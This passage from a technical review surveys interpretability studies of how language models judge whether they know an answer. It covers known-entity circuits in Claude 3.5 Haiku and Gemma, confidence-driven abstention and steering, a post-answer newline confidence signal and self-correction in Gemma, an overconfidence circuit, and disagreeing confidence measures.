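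Other studies question whether errors come from the same process as correct answers. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model answered factual questions wrongly, its retrieval components were still active but less well coordinated. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) reports that when a model had learned a fact but got it wrong, MLP layers lowered the probability of the correct answer and helped to produce the wrong one in the final layer. A detector could look for such differences, at least when the model has stored the right answer.

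*HACK* (2025) puts such cases in their own category, errors that a model makes with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors probably include some of these. Asked where Obama was born, one model might answer "Chicago" having learned only that he is connected with the city, while another might give the same answer despite having also learned that he was born in Honolulu. The second model has the information it would need to reject "Chicago". The first has no information that identifies Honolulu as the right answer, though a check might still detect that it has no birthplace for him.

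## How a model decides whether it knows enough to answer

A model that has not learned someone's birthplace can still avoid an error by declining to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this. They gave it an unfinished sentence about an invented person, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing in a chat format, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

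Next-token training favours the first response, because a sentence like that nearly always goes on to name a sport. Anthropic later trained the model to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant. But it still has to answer questions about people it has learned about, so something inside it must distinguish those people from people like Batkin.

### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this difference with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal signals that contributed to one output on one prompt. Neurons are poor units for such a diagram because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that uses 30 million features instead. A feature is inactive on most text and ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or first names. Researchers label each feature by reading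 the texts that activate it.

For each prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention weights into the substitute model and add error terms to correct its remaining mistakes. They can then calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers each later one. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

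A graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model until researchers test it by intervening on the real one, as they did with Texas. Nobody can interpret the error terms. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't show why an attention head copied information from one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Their results show that a mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it.

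### The known-entity circuit

In the graph for the Batkin question, sport-related features promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted an apology and outweighed them. The "can't answer" features receive input directly from features that respond to the chat format, so they seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further and also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

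When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Haiku declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about his name inhibits the "can't answer" features, which are active by default, so it doesn't need to detect that he is unknown.

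Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the "known answer" and "known entity" features while the model ran:

| Question | Normal response | Change to the features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Activated | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Inhibited | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
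| Name one paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activated | A hallucination |
| Name one paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Inhibited | Eventually declines |

The evidence that these features can make the model invent an answer is stronger than the evidence that the model can be made to hold back. Inhibiting them only sometimes made Haiku express uncertainty about Jordan, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make it decline that question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

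### A familiar name without the fact

Haiku was asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined to name a paper by Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study.

Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues think that recognising his name suppressed Haiku's refusal, even though Haiku could not recall any of his papers, and that it then produced a plausible guess. The guess resembles Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, since Karpathy is connected with deep learning. If Haiku had learned the title of one of his papers, however, the error would be partly a failure of recall.

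The label "known answer" may therefore overstate what the circuit detects. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or a guess, based on the names in the question, about what it is likely to know.

### Entity recognition in Gemma

An earlier study had found similar features in Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of features:

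h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each f is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that feature in this state. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero in any one state. Some features responded to athletes the model could recall facts about, and others to athletes or films it couldn't.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the model along these directions. They could make it refuse questions about known entities and invent attributes of unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. The two studies agree even though they used different kinds of feature on models from different developers, so the circuit is less likely to be a peculiarity of Haiku or a product of Anthropic's method.

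Ferrando and colleagues conclude that models can have "self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. This is reasonable if it means that some features predict whether the model can recall facts about a person or film. But a model may have learned which team an athlete plays for without learning their date of birth, and a feature that responds only to the athlete would respond the same way to a question about either.

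Recognition also does not depend on whether the stored facts are right. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the work to other languages. In Arabic, the model's confident answer was that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai, and steering the recognition features still worked. The experiment was small and informal, but the result is what we would expect if the features register whether the model has an answer, rather than whether that answer is correct.

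### Why a familiarity gate is not a check of the answer

The known-entity circuit works like a gate. It takes the question as input and acts on the first token of the response, before the model has written any answer. Checking an answer would require both the question and the answer as input.

If a model is asked which sport Michael Jordan is famous for, the gate opens because the name is familiar, and it would be just as open if the model were about to write "Tennis". The gate would therefore score exactly 0.5 on Gekhman and colleagues' measure K, which is how often right answers are ranked above wrong ones for a single question.

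Yet across many questions, the same gate can look like a good error detector. Imagine a model that answers 50 questions about familiar people and 50 about unfamiliar ones. It gets 45 of the first group right and 5 of the second (the numbers are invented). If we score each answer only by whether the name is familiar, and count ties as half, the AUROC is

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

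A detector can get this score without examining any answers. Such a detector would also miss all five errors about familiar people, which users are least likely to expect. Kadavath and colleagues' models did about as well on trivia when they predicted their success from the question alone.

This gate is still useful because it stops the model from inventing a sport for Batkin. In terms of the four questions in the first section, it carries information related to truth and the model uses that information, but it tracks familiarity.

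### Abstaining when confidence is low

A model could also decline to answer because it has evaluated the possible answers and has low confidence in all of them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in Nature Machine Intelligence, tested whether models do this. The study turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a multiple-choice test with four options per question. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options include Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

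The experiment had four phases:

1. The model chose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice and adjusted these probabilities so that they matched its actual accuracy on other questions.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
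3. The researchers steered the model's confidence up or down to see whether it abstained less or more.
4. The prompt gave the model a threshold between 0% and 100% and told it to abstain if its confidence was lower.

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 637 of 1,000 questions correctly. In the second, it abstained on 566, gave 300 right answers and gave 134 wrong ones. Its confidence from the first phase predicted when it would abstain. If c is that confidence, the fitted curve for a question of average difficulty is roughly

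P(abstain) = σ((0.77 − c)/0.20)

where σ is the same function as in Marks and Tegmark's probe. At a confidence of 77% the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, so Kumaran and colleagues call this its implicit threshold. The transition is gradual. The curve gives a 79% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 50%, and still 34% at a confidence of 90%.

The researchers compared confidence with three other explanations for abstention: how difficult the question was across 20 runs, how easily a search could find relevant text, and the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of the others. Difficulty is a fixed property of the question, while confidence also depends on how the model weighs the options in a particular run, so the result suggests that the model was doing more than sorting questions into familiar and unfamiliar. But none of the three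 alternatives directly measures how familiar the names in a question are, and confidence left much of the variation in abstention unexplained (a pseudo-R² of about 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

GPT-4o also used its confidence rather badly. Compared with the first phase, it gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones. Abstaining on 566 questions at random would have been only a little worse, losing about 361 right answers and avoiding about 205 wrong ones. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than its abstentions did, with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, answering only the 434 questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 94%, compared with the 69.1% it achieved on the questions it answered. The warning in the prompt may partly explain the poor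 abstentions, because it encouraged the model to reject questions for a reason that never applied.

### Steering confidence

The third phase required access to hidden states, so Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They took questions on which the model had chosen a correct option, and ranked them by margin:

margin = confidence in the best option − confidence in abstaining

They then averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt for 25 questions with a high margin and for 25 with a low one. The difference between the two averages was the steering vector. Using only correct answers was sensible, because it kept the vector from simply separating right answers from wrong ones.

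On 500 other questions, steering towards low confidence made the model abstain 66.5% of the time, and steering towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. We can calculate from these figures that the model got about 51% of the additional questions right, twice what it would have got by guessing. So when steered towards low confidence, the model withheld many answers that were nearly as likely to be right as the ones it gave.

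This shows that the direction influences whether the model abstains. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in an answer. The margin includes the model's confidence in abstaining, so the vector may partly encode a preference for the fifth option.

Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate two ways steering might work. It might shift confidence from abstaining to the real options, or it might change the rule the model uses to turn confidence into a decision. They attributed 67% of the effect to the first and 26% to the second. But Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option, abstaining, was more probable than the best of the other four. Measuring the shift between those two probabilities is very close to measuring the decision itself, so the measure would account for much of the effect whatever the vector encoded.

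The fourth phase has a different strength, which is that the researchers set the threshold themselves. Both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence had very large effects on whether it abstained. A model with only a fixed habit of declining unfamiliar questions would not respond this way. But the behaviour also depended on the prompt's wording. Gemma largely ignored the threshold under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

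These models do seem to act on a signal that correlates with being right, which Ying and colleagues did not find when they steered truth directions during ordinary question answering. It is less clear whether the signal is separate from answering. Kumaran and colleagues allow that confidence may result directly from generating the answer, although a confidence rating that the model stated in words also helped predict abstention. The test also put every candidate answer in the prompt, so the model could compare them before deciding whether to abstain, whereas Haiku has no such list when it is asked for a paper by Karpathy.

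### Judging a statement about a banana

Some evidence suggests that models use different mechanisms to produce an answer and to judge one they are given. Batson told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that Claude uses different mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The Decoder, in *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, reported that the two mechanisms are not connected. Batson compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, because nobody asks what the book really thinks.

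The published experiment that fits his description is by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They extended attribution graphs to explain why an attention head attends where it does. A head gives each earlier token a score based on the hidden state x at the current token and the hidden state y at the earlier one. If x is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and y is a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then, leaving out constants and errors,

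score = xᵀWy = Σ aᵢbⱼ(fᵢᵀWgⱼ)

where W is a matrix of learned weights. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, such as "yellow" and "banana".

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they changed "yellow" to "red" it answered "No". One set of attention heads, which they call concordance heads, attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set, the discordance heads, attended to it when the colour did not match. Each set activated different features further on, which led to "Yes" or "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

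For the question about a yellow banana, researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No", perhaps because the model needs several properties to match before it accepts a statement but can reject one over a single clear mismatch.

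The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum. It seemed to use features for numbers that are 5 apart, which match the 5 in the correct sum but not the 6 in the incorrect one. A mechanism that applies to both fruit and addition is a better candidate for a general check than a probe trained on one subject.

However, an answer can match without being true. Yellow is also the colour people most often mention with bananas, so a familiar falsehood would be a harder test of these heads.

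The experiment also does not support the claim that the two mechanisms are unconnected. Kamath and colleagues traced how Haiku judges a stated colour, but not how it names the colour when asked. Both tasks presumably draw on the same features for bananas. To show that the check is separable, researchers would have to ablate the concordance and discordance heads and find that Haiku can still name the colour.

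Another of their examples suggests that judging an option to be correct can be part of how a model answers a multiple-choice question. Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. "Correct answer" features activated at 1945, and attention heads used them to select option B. When the researchers suppressed these features there and added them to a wrong option, they could change the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace where the judgement came from, because error terms hid the earlier steps.

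## A confidence signal formed just after the answer

A model can't finish checking an answer before the answer ends. Two Google DeepMind studies of Gemma 3 27B found a signal at that point that affects both how confident the model says it is and whether it accepts its own answer as correct. Dharshan Kumaran led both studies, as well as the abstention study in the previous section. Google also develops Gemma, and the first paper discloses this as a conflict of interest.

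### When a model works out its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, released in March, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked when a model computes its verbal confidence, the confidence it states in words or numbers. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes it only when someone asks for a rating, by going back over the question and the answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates every answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result and retrieves it if someone asks.

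Gemma first answered general knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. For each question, the researchers then wrote a new prompt containing the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model's next token gave its rating.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about the newline right after the answer. Attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens, so the hidden states at the newline depend on the question, the answer and any earlier text, not on anything that follows. If changing those states changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant to confidence before it processed the request for a rating.

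However, the text before the newline might have encouraged the model to evaluate the answer, because the prompt opened by introducing a question and an answer that the model had "previously provided". The second study, released in April, used a plainer prompt that began with the question, and found a similar signal.

### Interventions at the newline

Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector much as in the abstention study, again using only correct answers, but contrasted 25 trials with very high ratings and 25 with very low ones. Adding the vector at the newline raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. These effects were largest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, where the model produces the rating, the effects peaked later, in layers 30 to 35.

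Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, at an earlier colon in the instructions, or at the colon before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first token. It did have an effect at the answer's last token, but that token is part of the answer, so changing its state could alter what the answer says as well as how the model evaluates it.

For activation patching, the researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials. This left the model without a specific answer to evaluate, and its rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer, and calculated

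recovery = (rating after restoring − rating without the answer) ÷ (original rating − rating without the answer)

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. If a rating had fallen from 85% to 5%, this would raise it to about 24%. Restoring the next token recovered nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered almost everything, which was inevitable because the model computes the rating directly from that state.

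Ablation gave similar results. Replacing the newline's state with an average over high- and low-confidence trials partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the final colon disrupted them from about layer 30, and ablating the token after the newline had no effect.

Patching restores everything stored at a position, so the newline might have held a copy of the answer rather than an evaluation of it. To test this, the researchers swapped newline states between trials with different questions. They gave 400 high-confidence trials the newline state from another high-confidence trial or from a low-confidence one, and did the same with 400 low-confidence trials. Each trial kept its own question and answer in the prompt.

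Swapping in the newline state from a low-confidence trial lowered high ratings, and swapping in one from a high-confidence trial raised low ratings. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between trials with the same confidence. If the newline held only the content of an answer, all of these swaps should have disrupted the rating to a similar degree. The effect peaked at layer 26 and was absent at the token after the newline. These swaps are the best evidence in the paper because they show that the state still works as a confidence signal when moved to an unrelated question.

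### How the signal reaches the rating

The researchers also blocked attention between particular tokens, 12 layers at a time, and counted how often the rating changed. For this test, they used a much shorter prompt that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9.

| Attention blocked | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% | no clear peak |
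| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% | no clear peak |
| Final colon to the newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline to the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The order in which information moves through the layers fits cached retrieval. Information passes from the answer to the newline in earlier layers, then from the newline to the final colon in later ones. The final colon doesn't seem to get information directly from the question and answer.

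However, the effects are small enough that the signal may also travel by other routes. With the original prompt, blocking the final colon's attention to the newline had no effect, probably because more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between them and can pass the signal on. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of ratings changed, and 40% still changed when they let only the newline attend to it.

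In the longer prompt, a lot of information about the answer reaches the rating through tokens other than the newline. Many of those tokens belong to the instructions that ask for the rating, so the model may do some of the evaluation in response to the request. The experiments do rule out the idea that the whole evaluation happens at the final colon. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the main route but not the only one.

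The team repeated the main tests with ratings from 0 to 100, with maths problems and multiple-choice questions, and with Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern mostly held, although the swap effect on multiple-choice questions was lopsided and some of it was not statistically significant. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping worked at the newline, but ablating it made no difference. The end of the model's written reasoning carried much of the same information, which may have made the newline redundant. These are the team's own replications, so they show that the result extends to other models but not that other researchers can reproduce it.

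### More than fluency, but no closer to the truth

The newline signal contains more than a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures of the tokens' log-probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Adding the newline's hidden state at layer 40 explained another 38%.

But whatever else goes into Gemma's ratings, they were no better a guide to correctness than the average log-probability alone. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the log-probability.

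### First-order and second-order confidence

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026) examines whether the newline signal also helps a model notice its mistakes. Its framework comes from Fleming and Daw (2017), who study confidence in human decisions. In a first-order system, the signal that selects an answer also supplies the confidence in it. In a second-order system, confidence comes from a further evaluation that uses partly different information, so it can indicate that the chosen answer is wrong.

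In a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the tokens. Gemma used greedy decoding, so it always chose the most probable next token. Suppose it is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45, "Canberra" 0.35 and "Melbourne" 0.20 (the numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token). It answers "Sydney". If it then checks the answer against the same probabilities, "Sydney" still ranks first, so the check gives no grounds for changing the answer. A second-order system could evaluate the finished answer, arrive at 0.30 for "Sydney" and 0.60 for "Canberra", and reject "Sydney".

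Kumaran and colleagues compare this with the difference between recall and recognition in human memory. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

They conclude that a purely first-order system cannot tell that it has made an error, which is slightly too strong. If a calibrated first-order system gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45, it could work out that this answer is more likely wrong than right, even though it has no better candidate. Greedy decoding also picks the most probable next token, which may not lead to the most probable answer. If "Boston" has a probability of 0.40, "New" has 0.60, and "York" follows "New" 55% of the time, the model writes "New York", which has a probability of only 0.33. A system that compared whole answers could prefer "Boston" without any second-order signal. The useful question is therefore whether a model's verdicts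 on its answers depend on more than token probabilities.

### How many errors Gemma catches

Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence, with instructions not to reason or explain. It then saw each question again with its own answer and had to reply "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct. Finally, it gave a second answer. The first answers were 75.5% correct. Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which works out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

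| First answer | Endorsed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

A rejection is fairly reliable, since 78 of the 93 rejected answers (84%) were wrong. An endorsement is much less informative. Of the endorsed answers, 82% were correct, compared with 75.5% of all answers, and more than two-thirds of the wrong answers were endorsed.

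The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"). It treats each verdict as a cut-off on a scale of evidence that the answer is correct, and assumes that the evidence for right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(share of correct answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. For Gemma,

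d′ = z(0.98) − z(0.68) = 2.054 − 0.468 = 1.59

A model that endorsed right and wrong answers equally often would score 0. The paper reports 1.67, which differs from the score calculated from the rounded endorsement rates only because of rounding. For example, unrounded rates of 98.5% and 69.2% would give the reported score.

Gemma's cut-off is lenient, which is partly reasonable because three-quarters of the answers are correct. A cut-off halfway between the two curves would catch about 79% of the errors but also reject 21% of the correct answers. That would produce about 213 mistaken verdicts per 1,000 questions, compared with 182 in the table.

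The researchers also had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the related but clearly wrong ones, and 2% of the unrelated ones. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of questions. Gemma's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, whereas most of GPT-4o's wrong answers were to questions Gemma had answered correctly. Even so, the test shows that Gemma's verdict depends on the answer as well as the question, which a familiarity gate like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku could not produce.

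### Did the check produce the corrections?

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second, with no outside help. In earlier tests of self-correction, accuracy had mostly stayed the same or fallen. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the improvement can't be due to sampling luck, because Gemma always output its most probable token. They conclude that the evaluation must have given the model new access to what it had learned.

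Gemma may simply have done better the second time because it had room to reason. The first prompt asked for a short answer without reasoning, but the final one set no length limit, and the second answers often contained reasoning or restated the question. Kamoi and colleagues found the same kind of problem in earlier studies, where the first attempt was not the best the model could give. Longer answers are also harder to grade. GPT-4o's grades agreed with a simple text match for 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second ones.

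The pattern of changes also suggests that something besides the verdict affected which answers Gemma changed. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but also 27% of the wrong answers it had just endorsed. The endorsed answers made up about 328 of the 856 wrong answers it changed. About a third of the new answers were correct, whether or not Gemma had rejected the first one.

### What the newline probe predicts

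Next, the researchers trained linear probes on the newline's hidden state at layer 30 and compared them with the answer's log-probability and with Gemma's stated confidence. These are the AUROCs:

| Target | Answers tested | Log-probability | Verbal confidence | Newline probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict | All | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict | Wrong | 0.481 | 0.737 | 0.958 |
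| Whether Gemma changes its answer | Wrong | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.921 |
| Whether the new answer is correct | Wrong and changed | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.614 |

Among wrong answers, log-probability doesn't predict which ones Gemma will reject (0.481), while verbal confidence predicts this fairly well (0.737). Another analysis in the paper gives similar results (0.530 and 0.703). This is good evidence that the verdict is more than a readout of token probabilities, as the second-order account predicts.

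The paper gives two figures, 0.958 and 0.892, for how well the newline probe's score predicts whether Gemma will accept or reject a wrong answer. The 0.958 comes from the cross-validated comparison with the other predictors, and the 0.892 accompanies a plot of the scores for accepted and rejected errors. The paper does not explain the difference. Neither figure measures how well the probe detects truth, because every answer in this group is wrong.

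The first three rows of the table all concern what Gemma will do. The researchers trained the verdict probe on Gemma's own verdicts, and its score correlates at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma later favours "Y" over "N", but at only 0.46 with whether the answer is correct. So Gemma has largely formed its verdict at the newline, before it has processed the request to verify. Because the probe predicts Gemma's verdicts so closely, it also reproduces their mistakes, including the approval of two-thirds of the wrong answers.

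Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the signal is separate from general knowledge of the topic. They trained another probe to predict how often Gemma would get a question right in 20 attempts, and found that its weights were almost perpendicular to those of the verdict probe (cosine similarity 0.007). This is weak evidence on its own, because two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores if the parts of the hidden state they read are correlated. A more persuasive result is that the newline score still improved predictions of Gemma's later behaviour after they controlled for the results of those 20 attempts.

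### Predicting which errors Gemma can fix

The last row of the table does concern truth, specifically whether the second answer is correct. The newline probe predicts this better than the other signals, which barely beat guessing. The paper presents this as evidence that Gemma encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix a mistake, but an AUROC of 0.614 on 856 answers supports only a weak signal.

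The figure was 0.679 for Qwen2.5-7B and between 0.81 and 0.86 for the wrong answers written by GPT-4o. The higher figures are less impressive because Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly by itself. The probe could predict whether Gemma would recover from a wrong answer just by detecting whether Gemma could answer the question correctly.

The AUROC was even higher, 0.862, on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But MNLI has only three possible labels, so a model that rejects one has two left to choose from. A probe trained to predict successful corrections on one task scored no higher than about 0.55 on the other. If there is a signal for whether an error can be fixed, it seems to differ from task to task.

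A probe for the verdict transferred well from MNLI to TriviaQA (0.934) but poorly in the other direction (0.587). Gemma's verdicts were much less sensitive to errors on the analysed MNLI cases, with a d′ of 0.53. Among the answers it endorsed there, its average stated confidence was higher for wrong answers (0.61) than for correct ones (0.57), so a signal that tracks confidence can be stronger for wrong answers.

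### The same signal at two positions

To test whether Gemma uses the newline signal to reach its verdict, the researchers again replaced the answer's tokens with averages, this time on 1,000 questions. This lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, so Gemma could barely detect its errors from the question alone. Restoring the newline's state at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, which recovered about 74% of the loss. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 recovered all of the loss, and restoring the token after the newline recovered none. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same replacement lowered d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, so much of that model's apparent error detection could come from recognising hard questions.

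Ablating the newline alone had almost no effect on Gemma's verdicts. Ablating the last answer token at layer 27 reduced d′ to 0.82, and ablating both reduced it to 0.31. The newline therefore contributes, but ablating it has little effect as long as the last answer token is intact. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

Patching at the newline could also have restored a copy of the answer, which Gemma might then have evaluated at a later token. The swap experiment in the March study makes this less likely for confidence ratings, but the April study did not repeat the experiment for verdicts.

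These results are also limited evidence that the check is separable from answering. The last answer token carries both the answer and some of the evaluation, so the researchers can't remove one there without damaging the other. The newline is a separate position, but the same layers and weights process every token. Kumaran and colleagues cite Teplica and colleagues (2025), who found that the same components contribute to a model's accuracy and to its estimates of uncertainty. Neither DeepMind study identified the heads or MLP layers that carry out the evaluation, so neither could test whether removing them would change Gemma's answers.

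### Where inflated confidence comes from

Even if a model evaluates its answer well at the newline, the confidence it reports to the user could be distorted. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied the final step, in which a model turns its evaluation into a number. They used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small models that often give wrong answers with high confidence.

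Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt with the correct answer in its place. They measured the model's preference for high ratings as

preference = average score of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average score of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

where each score is the one the model gives to the first token of that rating, before converting scores to probabilities. They then selected the cases where inserting the correct answer sharply lowered this preference, and traced which components were responsible for the difference.

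In both models, the most important components were a few MLP layers and attention heads in the middle and later layers, acting at the final token. These components were largely the same across three sets of questions. Removing 3,000 connections between components, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings in the selected cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this circuit responds to whichever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

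This finding and the DeepMind results can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A model could form a partly informative evaluation at the newline and then raise nearly every rating at the final token. Zhao and colleagues' component tests changed hidden states only at the final token, so they could not show what an earlier position contributes. The researchers also selected cases in which the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one, where a truth-sensitive evaluation is least likely to show up. They accept that the circuit is only part of the system that estimates confidence.

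Steering or ablating the top ten components greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, ablation reduced Llama's expected calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Ablation also reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), from 0.495 to 0.161.

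However, a model that answered 20% of questions correctly and rated every answer at 20% would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Llama's results on these two measures therefore don't show that ablation made it any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Ablation may only have lowered all the ratings to a more realistic level.

### Confidence signals that disagree in conversation

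Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that different measures of a model's confidence don't rise and fall together, as they should if a single evaluation lay behind them all. He asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 TriviaQA questions, sent a follow-up message after each answer, and compared four signals before and after the message: stated confidence, the likelihood of the answer's tokens, P(True) as Kadavath and colleagues defined it, and a linear probe trained to predict whether the first answer was correct. He did not retrain the probe after the follow-up.

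| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Objects and offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Objects and offers the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Tran's probe is the most relevant to the DeepMind results. Tran trained it to predict whether answers were correct, but its score rose by 0.32 on average when the model was asked again and kept a wrong answer, even on questions outside the probe's training data. The score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model settles on, not the truth. If a probe trained on correctness can track the model's choice instead, there is even less reason to treat a probe trained on a model's verdicts as a truth detector.

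The result held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and, after some data cleaning, for Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models. Tran did not test Gemma, and he averaged last-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, so he did not measure the newline signal. He also did not steer the models, so the results are correlational.

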